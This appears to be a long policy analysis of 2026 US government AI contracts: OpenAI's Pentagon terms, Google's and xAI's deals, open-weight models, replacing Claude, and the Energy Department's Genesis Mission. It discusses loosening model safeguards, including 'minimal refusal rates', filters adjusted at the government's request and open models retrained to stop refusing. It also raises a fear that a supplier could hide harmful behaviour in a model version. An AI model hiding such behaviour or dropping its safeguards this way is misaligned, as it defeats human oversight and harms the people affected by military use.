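Ending the contract could be more effective for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are hosted in the cloud, while Anthropic's delivered copies of Claude would have kept running. That depends on whether OpenAI or its hosting partner can shut off the classified service. Even if one of them can, any misuse that led OpenAI to end the contract would already have happened. OpenAI might also hesitate if the Pentagon denied any breach, because a company that ends a contract and then loses in court may owe damages.

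The Pentagon might also try to stop OpenAI from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Any supplier whose model becomes as important as Claude was could face the same response.

#### Can the agreement freeze the law?

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its limits would still apply if the government later loosened the rules. This would matter particularly for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on them without Congress. Trump ordered an update to that directive in June.

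The published clauses only partly support the claim. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) point to the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which has no date. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when someone uses the system. The years attached to the surveillance statutes, as in "FISA Act of 1978", identify the laws and do not obviously exclude later amendments.

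The agreement gives a version date for Directive 3000.09 in its sentence about testing, but its sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with one that required less human involvement, OpenAI could argue that the old testing standard still applied, but it would have a weaker argument for keeping the old standard of human control.

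Mulligan said that OpenAI intended the contract to refer to the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed". Intent can matter when a contract is ambiguous, but Astral Codex Ten and the lawyer it consulted thought this reading highly unusual. Jain saw nothing in the released text to stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. A sentence stating that every cited rule applies as it stood on February 27, 2026 would remove most of the doubt, but OpenAI has not published one.

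### What the released documents add

The February 27 contract document confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military. According to The Intercept, they are to help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations.

This fits OpenAI's promise of cleared engineers. OpenAI publicly described them as "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in the released wording their job is to make the system work. An engineer who spends months helping a command connect a model to its targeting software may well notice a forbidden use, but nothing in the unredacted text gives that engineer the authority to stop it.

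The authority might be in a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted the whole section. It could establish OpenAI's control over its classifiers and a procedure for reporting violations. It could equally let the Pentagon overrule the company's safeguards, or cover only the Pentagon's supervision of its own users. The heading shows that the agreement addresses oversight, which the public did not know in March.

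OpenAI also mentioned a Pentagon working group on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, with members from AI companies, cloud providers and the department. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum but did not say that it could make decisions.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contentious passage in the released documents concerns how often OpenAI's military models should refuse requests. A version of the amended agreement labeled P00003 lists, among the items OpenAI had to deliver, the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these models as ones that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

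On February 6, OpenAI and the government both signed another document, which suggests that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The released pages do not mark P00003 as a draft.

The Justice Department lawyer handling the case initially confirmed to The Intercept that P00003 was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and that the document might be a draft. He promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the government would supply the correct one, but did not say when.

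Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language. According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said more narrowly that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement would still be true if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February before a later version replaced it.

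The signed page of February 6 may refer to the text with the disputed phrase, as The Intercept's account implies, or to a corrected P00003 that the government failed to release. OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators often exchange several drafts under the same number, but the government's first answer supported The Intercept. The government has the document that could resolve the question.

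The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out the text beneath it. OpenAI therefore still had a task involving special models for national security, or at least a section about one. The public cannot see whether the definition of "Mission Models" changed.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean something more modest, such as training a model to refuse less often when it handles classified material, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A model that refuses whenever missiles are mentioned would be of little use to an analyst. OpenAI wrote in February that it would not provide "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance. It could keep that promise and still provide a model that refuses very little, depending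 on which safeguards it considers key.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for the language. In the drone and phone records cases, the contract gives the Pentagon so much discretion that a refusal by the model might be the only thing preventing a use OpenAI had publicly ruled out. As of early December 2026, no corrected version of the document appears to be public.

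## Google, xAI and the other suppliers that replaced Claude

xAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI agreed to do the same a few days later, and Google followed in late April. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, and by September it had moved most of its classified work off Claude.

### xAI signs first

On February 23, a defense official confirmed that xAI would let the military use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard and that Claude had been the only model available in those systems until then. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his ultimatum.

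The Pentagon needed an alternative to Claude for its threat to cut off Anthropic to be credible. A week earlier, a senior official had said that if the Pentagon did so, there would "have to be an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude. But Hegseth could now tell Amodei that a competitor had accepted the clause.

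Little else is known about xAI's terms. The contract papers the government released to The Intercept include a "System Oversight" section for OpenAI but none for xAI or Google. xAI and Google may still have such a section, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

### What Google reportedly agreed to

Google's agreement is also secret, but the news site The Information described parts of it, and other outlets quoted the wording. Tom's Hardware reported that, under one clause, the military should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

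That wording is weak in two ways. In a contract, "should not" often expresses an expectation, while "shall not" creates a duty. The final phrase may also apply to surveillance, not just weapons, in which case the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as a human oversaw it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

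Google's agreement with the Pentagon gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Google could still object to an unlawful use, but it would first have to learn of that use, and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably already have approved it.

Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", 9to5Google reports. If a filter stopped Gemini from ranking suspected weapons depots as targets, for example, Google would apparently have to help change it. The quoted wording covers only settings and filters, so it is less clear whether Google would have to retrain Gemini if the model itself refused. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, which would let it leave such a filter in place.

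Google says it remains committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A company can keep its engineers off a particular weapon by withdrawing, but it has much less control over how the military uses a general-purpose model.

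About 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the classified deal. In 2018, a similar protest led Google to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. This time the company's leaders did not give in, according to Fortune (2026).

### The agreements of May 1

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies were to provide their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at impact level 6 (Secret) and level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon initially named seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later.

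These agreements were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were already on contract and others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A *Wall Street Journal* article republished in To Vima reported that six deals were complete and Amazon was still negotiating. The Pentagon did not announce what it would pay or when each model would be available.

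| Company | What it offers | What is public about its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Accepted "all lawful use" in February |
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT | Some clauses published by the company |
| Google | Gemini | Wording reported in the press |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, a family of open models | Covers Nemotron; terms not published |
| Reflection AI | Open models, none released by May | A "shared understanding", in the company's words |
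| Microsoft | Cloud computing and its own AI tools | No terms published |
| Amazon Web Services | Mainly cloud computing | Reportedly still in talks on May 1 |
| Oracle | Mainly cloud computing | Joined hours after the first announcement |

The terms probably differ between companies. Hashim (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* that an unnamed company obtained a requirement for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. In a July 6 letter, Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She complained that Congress had received no details beyond the lawful-use standard, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic.

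### Why Nvidia and Reflection matter for control

The chip company Nvidia and Reflection, a startup it has invested in, offer the Pentagon open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do not publish the weights of their leading models.

Nvidia's standard license for open models gives the user far more control than the other companies' known terms do. It grants a free, "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, modify and distribute the models, but users lose that right if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model (NVIDIA, 2026). The license contains no usage policy, though users must obey export and sanctions law. The Pentagon may have negotiated different terms, but it has little reason to accept narrower rights than Nvidia offers the public.

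If the hypothetical repair depot's model, Tern, had been open, the depot could have retrained it to answer the question about the ejection seat instead of waiting for Harrow. Harrow also could not have threatened to withdraw the model. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks, by contrast, kept the refusals that Anthropic had trained into them.

Open weights also remove an outside check. If the Pentagon trained a model to stop refusing some kind of request, no supplier would be in a position to object, and probably none would know. The military would have to find and correct the model's faults itself or pay someone to do it, because Nvidia licenses the models "as is". It would still depend on the developer for better versions.

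Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are often better for national security because their attributes are fully known and users can easily adapt them. Engineers who have a model's weights can study it in depth, but its attributes are not fully known because they cannot predict its answer to every prompt. Under Secretary Emil Michael fears that Anthropic might hide a harmful behavior in a new version of Claude. An open model could also contain a hidden harmful behavior, although more people can look for it.

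It is unclear how much the military uses these models. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a plan for Palantir to run Nemotron on isolated government networks, where agencies could train it on their own data and own the resulting weights. Its examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways, and it names no Pentagon system. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter in July.

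### Moving the work off Claude

The most important system to move off Claude was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps commanders choose targets. *Washington Post* sources cited by McNamee said that Maven, with Claude built in, generated targets and ranked them by priority in real time during the war with Iran. The military had also used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

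To replace a model in such a system, engineers have to remove the old model from each piece of software separately, and the new one must pass security reviews before it goes onto a classified network. One expert told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

Users also have to adjust, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. For example, an analyst may have learned that Claude tends to overlook vehicles parked under trees, and so always checks for them. If the replacement finds those vehicles but sometimes confuses similar place names, the analyst needs to check for those errors instead. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that people tend to assume machines work better than they do, which makes the first months with an unfamiliar model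 particularly risky.

The Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American, and the total cost is unknown. Palantir and other contractors probably did much of the work, so some of the cost may be hidden in their existing contracts.

Some parts of the military moved sooner than others. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's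 Claude*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1 (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026).

The 180-day deadline that the Pentagon set itself in March passed on September 1 or 2. On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago".

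The Pentagon therefore missed its original deadline, though not by much if Michael's forecast was right. His statement doesn't show that it finished in September. It is also unclear whether he was counting users, systems or tasks, and whether he included the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring despite the ban. Even a small share of the tasks could include some of the hardest to move.

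### Are the replacements as good?

Michael said the change had "been great". He told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". If he was right, opinion of Grok had improved a good deal since February. Grok itself may have improved too, since AI companies release better models every few months.

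But Michael had an interest in describing the switch as a success, and he was reporting what users liked. Accuracy matters more than speed when a model has to pick the right building. Users may also have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products and had little reason to install new versions.

The official who got more done with Claude at home was comparing it with government systems in general, so that account is not good evidence that Claude outperformed the models that replaced it. A better test would give each model the same classified tasks and have reviewers count the errors without knowing which model produced each answer. Warren asked Hegseth what testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of suppliers' models. The Pentagon had cited the number of people using its GenAI.mil portal and the time they saved when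 it announced the May agreements, but it gave no error rates.

### Who had leverage over whom

Anthropic could not keep its two bans, even though in February it supplied the only model on the classified networks, the country was about to go to war, and defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. A customer's dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier can withhold something the customer needs soon. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude it had delivered, and Amodei had promised to help with an orderly handover. It could have refused to supply newer versions, but the Pentagon could fight for several months with the versions it had.

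The Pentagon's bargaining position improved with each company that signed. In early March, just after the Pentagon had lost its main supplier, OpenAI persuaded it to add two sentences on surveillance. By late April the Pentagon had agreements with xAI and OpenAI, and Google reportedly accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's. The difference could have other explanations, since OpenAI had to respond to a user boycott and Google may not have wanted stronger limits. But a company that insists on conditions now risks losing the work to a competitor that doesn't.

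Some defense officials hoped the May deals would also push Anthropic to give way, according to a *New York Times* report that Warren cites. Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in October, after an appeals court had upheld it (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

Michael's answer to dependence is "diversity of supply". It will work only if the Pentagon keeps at least two models installed and tested in the same software, because the technical work after the agreements were signed was the slow part in 2026. It also does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, whose software connects the models to the military's data and users in Maven. The Pentagon can now replace OpenAI's model there with xAI's, but a dispute with Palantir would affect access to both.

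## The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

While the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Claude, the Department of Energy kept Anthropic as a partner in the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. Google, OpenAI and xAI are also partners. The program brings the four companies closer to the national laboratories' scientists, data and research problems. Most of their known commitments in return are in memoranda and pledges rather than contracts.

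### What the founding order requires

President Trump started the program on November 24, 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He compared the program to the Manhattan Project. He put the Energy Secretary in charge and told the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to coordinate the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is the program's director.

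The mission's main task is to build the "American Science and Security Platform", which is supposed to connect the department's supercomputers and secure cloud systems with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and automated laboratories. A team looking for a better battery material, for example, could train a model on decades of laboratory measurements and have an agent pick 50 promising compounds. A robotic laboratory would make and test them, and the team would add the results to the model's training data.

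Trump set a series of deadlines for the Energy Secretary:

- By January 23, 2026, propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the program.
- By February 22, identify the available computers, including those of industry partners.
- By March 24, choose the first data and models, and plan how to add other data securely.
- By July 22, review the laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction.
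- By August 21, "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" on at least one challenge.

The last deadline requires only an attempt, and only if funding is available. The order provides no funding because only Congress can appropriate it.

#### Access, ownership and data

Trump left most of the rules for private partners to the department. The Secretary must create standard agreements for working with companies, including cooperative research agreements, and design these partnerships to protect federal research and "maximize public benefit". He must also "establish clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the program produces. The order sets no deadline for these rules.

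Ownership of inventions could be hard to settle. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes a new catalyst, a government robot makes it, and a university chemist explains why it works. All three institutions could claim a share of the invention. Under a cooperative research agreement, the government would normally get a free license to use the catalyst, but it would get no rights to the agent. If the company had trained its model further on federal data, the parties would have to agree on whether the company could keep the improved version. The order calls for "model-sharing agreements" but does not specify who should own such a model.

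Companies that want access to the program's data, models or computers must be vetted and follow "uniform and stringent" rules on data. These requirements will matter more as the program expands beyond physics and energy. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announces a project that uses the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on veterans' health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier. The records can stay on government machines if the model runs on those supercomputers, but their protection depends much more on the contract if researchers use a company's cloud.

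The order contains nothing specific about a company's usage policy, its model's refusals or its right to withdraw a model. The department has to deal with these in its agreements with each partner.

### The 24 memoranda

On December 18, 2025, the department announced "collaboration agreements" with 24 organizations. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), all 24 had signed memoranda of understanding. Besides the four frontier AI companies, they included Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and several startups. Each had either responded to a public request for information or already had a relevant project with the department or its laboratories.

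The department's announcement did not include the text of the memoranda. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with a path to "potential follow-on agreements" for specific projects. By that description, the memorandum did not require OpenAI to deliver a model or the department to buy one. The news aggregator Particle News also describes the documents as memoranda rather than service contracts.

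The memoranda are not all identical. Joseph Krause, chief executive of Radical AI, a startup with a robotic laboratory, said his company "went back and forth" to customize its text, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Other companies may have negotiated firmer or looser promises than OpenAI describes.

The department added that any products made for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic". This presumably means they should work with more than one company's technology, which would make it easier to replace a supplier. It is unclear whether the memoranda require this or the department was only describing its plans.

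#### What the four companies offered

OpenAI proposed to expand its work with the national laboratories, possibly to include fusion energy. Its models were already on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. It had also helped organize an event at nine laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried AI models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback to guide the development of later systems.

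Google DeepMind offered its AI tools for science to laboratory researchers, according to Particle News. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Google then promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits in July 2026. Google increased its pledge to $150 million in October.

Anthropic also pledged $150 million in October. The department's announcement of the memoranda did not specify what Anthropic or any other signatory would provide.

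xAI's contribution is the hardest to identify. It signed a memorandum, and the Department of Energy includes it in a list of collaborators. But it is not among the seven contributors named in IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), a report on the October pledges, which came from 11 companies.

### What the government is spending

Officials have announced many sums for Genesis, and some of them overlap.

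| Date | Announcement | Amount | Source and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First awards | $320 million | Energy Department funding, mostly for national laboratories |
| March 2026 | Call for research proposals | $293 million | Energy Department funding |
| July 2026 | Federal commitments | More than $5 billion | More than 15 agencies, which also contribute data and facilities |
| July 2026 | Partner commitments | More than $800 million | Computing, models, expertise and some direct funding |
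| October 2026 | 12 larger research awards | $159 million | Energy Department funding |
| October 2026 | Industry pledges | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the first $320 million went largely to the government's own laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory. According to GovConWire, the money was for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories. This spending could give the government more control than buying access to a chatbot, because a laboratory that trains its own scientific model can keep the weights. But such models are specialized, so one that predicts how an alloy will crack cannot replace Claude or ChatGPT for writing code or reading papers.

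The White House described the $5 billion as "Federal commitments" and said agencies would contribute awards, funding opportunities, data and research facilities. It did not separate new money from resources the agencies already had. AIP reports that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. If the White House counted both sums, the Pentagon's share is about 30% of the total. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 spending bills, so much of this money was still only planned.

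#### The 297 projects

The department's research awards are much smaller than the $5 billion headline. In July it selected 278 projects, using over $250 million from its own budget. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gives these figures for who leads them:

- Universities lead 168.
- National laboratories lead 87.
- Companies lead 19.
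- Nonprofit organizations lead 4.

The largest award is $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. Most of the others must be far smaller. According to Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a post on a vendor's blog, a Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. The nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects between them, including work on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

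In October the department added 12 Phase II projects and six Phase I projects. It reported a first-year total of 297, although the announced numbers add up to 296. The July and October awards total more than $400 million, which is well above the $293 million in the original call but less than a tenth of the $5 billion.

According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the new project leaders include MIT, Harvard, Fermilab and Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Commonwealth will build a digital copy of its experimental fusion machine so it can simulate ways of running the machine before trying them on the real one.

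#### Weapons work

Some of the program's challenges concern weapons. In one, the Pentagon and NNSA will combine AI agents with established simulations to speed up the design, testing and certification of "conventional and nuclear weapon components". In another, NNSA will automate tests of new materials for nuclear weapons work.

The White House did not name the AI models for either. To use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, the agencies may have to negotiate an exception to that company's ban on weapons work. They could also train their own model or use an open one.

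### What the companies' pledges are worth

Most of the companies' contributions go through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 to bring laboratories and private partners together. By July its members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic organizations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). They had committed more than $800 million in support.

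In October the White House announced a much larger sum, $2.4 billion from 11 companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, describes the contributions as AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million, so the two chipmakers account for more than 60% of the total. OpenAI pledged $200 million. It is unclear whether the total includes commitments the same companies made in July.

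A credit lets the recipient use one company's services up to a stated dollar value, at prices the company sets and often before an expiry date. Unlike cash, credits can't be used by a laboratory to hire scientists, repair a microscope or buy AI from another supplier.

Neither Wilkinson nor IANS reports how the companies valued their pledges. If they used list prices, the totals are higher than an agency would have paid. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes a discount that would reduce the price of $150 million of Claude to $90 million. OpenAI's 50% federal discount would reduce $200 million to $100 million.

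The cost to the companies is probably even lower. They pay for chips and electricity but otherwise give up only potential profit, and unused credits cost them almost nothing. The cost is higher when computing capacity is short, because a company may have to turn away a paying customer to serve a laboratory.

The credits can still be very useful to scientists. A university team with $500,000 for nine months may need most of it for salaries. Free computing would let the team run a large experiment it could not otherwise afford, or compare several companies' models before choosing one.

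#### What companies get in return

OpenAI is fairly open about its interest, writing that its science program depends on close work with experts, access to scientific facilities and testing "in the environments where science actually happens". If 200 physicists report where a model's reasoning fails, OpenAI learns about weaknesses its own staff might never find. The national laboratories are also respected customers whose choices other research institutions may copy.

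Free use can also lead to sales once the credits run out. Jessica Tillipman gave the same warning about the government-wide offers of AI tools for a dollar or less. The risk is smaller here if teams try products from several of the 11 companies, but a nine-month project leaves little time to compare them.

The companies also gain some influence over policy. On the day OpenAI announced its memorandum, it sent the White House recommendations on science and technology, arguing that access to frontier models and computing, which it sells, was essential to discovery. Its advice may be right, but officials should weigh it as they would any supplier's advice about a purchase.

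### Which promises bind an AI company?

The memoranda probably do not require any AI company to deliver a model. The October pledges are more specific because they state dollar values, but public pledges are usually hard to enforce. A laboratory has a firmer right to the credits once a company signs an agreement to supply them, and that agreement may include the company's usage policy and allow the company to change the service.

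Research awards are more binding, because the recipient has to carry out the agreed research once both sides sign. Before then, the department negotiates terms with the recipient and can withdraw for any reason. It warned in July that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding".

Such an award would bind an AI company only if the company leads a project or joins one as a partner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems and IBM each lead one, but neither is one of the four frontier AI companies. According to the department's July announcement, 157 of the 342 participating institutions are companies. The announcement does not name them, so it does not show whether Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI is taking part. A partner's duties would depend on its agreement with the team's leader and could range from providing a few accounts to supplying engineers and a specially trained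 model.

According to Wilkinson, the department required every large team to include a private-sector partner and encouraged small teams to do so. Such partnerships do not guarantee that an AI developer will keep a particular model available.

The department has told the winning teams that they will get "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", but it depends on the companies to keep that promise. If a company retired a model halfway through a nine-month project, the team might have no purchase contract to rely on. The team could switch to another partner's model if it had built its software to work with more than one, but it would have to repeat its tests.

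### Results after one year

So far, officials have announced mostly organizational results. They have recruited partners, chosen projects and expanded the program to more than 15 agencies. In June the Energy Department started a $1 billion partnership with Japan, the program's first international participant.

The Department of Energy promised the July winners access to the platform, so at least part of it exists. But *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a department web page updated in September 2026, still described the platform as something the program "is building". The August deadline for demonstrating an initial capability had passed by then, but the department could have met it with a demonstration on one challenge, without finishing the platform.

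It is too early to judge the 297 projects. A nine-month project that began as soon as the department selected it in July would end in April 2027. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" when they combined AI with scientific expertise, but the announcement described the teams' plans rather than their findings. Some of the plans will be easy to check, such as a University of California San Diego team's plan to make a database of RNA structures five times larger.

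The program's main goal will be much harder to assess. The Energy Department wants to double "the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade, while the White House describes the goal as doubling research output. Counting papers would be a poor measure, because AI can help scientists produce twice as many without doubling their discoveries. Counting useful new materials or treatments would be better, but it takes years to show that they are useful.

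Trump also required the Energy Secretary to report on progress every year, with the first report due by November 24, 2026. The reports must cover scientific advances and the outcomes of partnerships with companies, so they would be a good source on whether the pledges have produced anything useful. But the order only requires the Secretary to send them to the President, not to publish them.

### Did Genesis take money from other research?

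The Genesis Mission could leave less money for other scientists, even if all its own projects are good. The vendor Granted AI argues that the program has no new appropriations and draws on the existing budget of the department's Office of Science, which also pays for tens of thousands of ordinary research grants. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) raises the broader concern that the agencies leading the work on AI faced significant budget cuts that could undermine the program's goals.

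A year after the program began, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis", according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

AIP reports that the July awards used the department's own budget, so the critics are right about the source of at least some of the money. This does not prove that other scientists lost grants. Some of the Genesis projects may be research, such as particle physics at MIT, that the department would have funded anyway but that now uses more AI. The best test would be to compare the number and value of ordinary grants in each field before and after the program started, adjusting for changes in the overall budget.

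The companies' AI credits do little to answer the complaint, because a researcher who loses a grant cannot use them to pay a graduate student. If ordinary grants do shrink, the $2.4 billion could make federal support for science look more generous while laboratories have less money for people and equipment.

### How Anthropic remained a partner

Anthropic signed its memorandum ten weeks before Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. NNSA then paused its work with Claude, but it is unclear whether the department also suspended the memorandum. If its terms were as loose as those in OpenAI's memorandum, officials could have stopped holding meetings without formally suspending it.

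The Energy Department could keep working with Anthropic because Judge Rita Lin had blocked the President's order, and the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only the Pentagon. Neither measure prevented the department from accepting Anthropic's $150 million pledge, which the White House announced on October 8.

The department could still have dropped Claude for its own lawful reasons, but the administration chose to accept Anthropic's help and publicize it. It had practical reasons to do so. Lawrence Livermore had relied on Claude before the dispute, and the new credits would cost the government nothing. Less than three weeks later, GSA announced its discount agreement for Claude, which Constantin reports could save the government an estimated $1 billion.

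The Pentagon's part in Genesis could still complicate researchers' use of Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the justification for excluding Anthropic, endorsed the program in July and promised more Pentagon investment in AI. A university team funded only by the Energy Department should be able to use Anthropic's credits. A team that also has a Pentagon contract may have to keep Claude out of the Pentagon-funded part of its project, even when both parts use the same data and software.

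## Whether contracts should set the limits on government use of AI

The limits on what the US government may do with a frontier model depend largely on which company supplied it. Anthropic insisted on banning mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI tied its limits mostly to existing law, and Google reportedly settled for a statement of what the military "should not" do. These terms affect many people who had no part in the negotiations, such as Americans whose location records an agency buys and civilians living near a target.

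The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the use of contracts to limit how the government uses AI "regulation by contract". She objects to it whichever side gets the better terms, because she thinks Congress and the courts should set those limits.

### Tillipman's argument

Her first premise is that the parties negotiate in private. Laws normally go through public debate and a vote, and regulations through public comment, but officials and a company negotiate the terms of an AI agreement between themselves. Even members of Congress have had trouble seeing the terms. In March 2026 Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the full terms he had offered OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July she was still asking for contract texts. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a contract can reveal what a weapon does, but an enemy would learn very little from a rule on searching Americans' phone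 records.

Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, Anthropic's two bans no longer applied, whereas a statute would have applied equally to Grok, Gemini and any model the government built for itself. The limits can be even weaker if the military gets a model through another company's software. Tillipman points out that the relevant restrictions may then be in a separate commercial agreement between the developer and that company.

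The parties can change a contract's terms by agreeing to modify it. Tillipman objects that public anger, not formal legal review, prompted OpenAI's March changes. Those changes tightened the limits, but the parties could later loosen them without a vote or an announcement.

Finally, the Pentagon has little reason to enforce a contractual limit on itself, so enforcement falls to the company, which has to learn of a violation and then risk its next contract by objecting. In the hypothetical search of phone records around a naval base, a delivery driver whom the office tracked to her home would have good reason to object, but she is not a party to OpenAI's agreement and probably could not sue under it.

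Tillipman thinks the administration is making this worse by cutting back the general purchasing rules. When those rules supply fewer default terms, more depends on what each company can negotiate.

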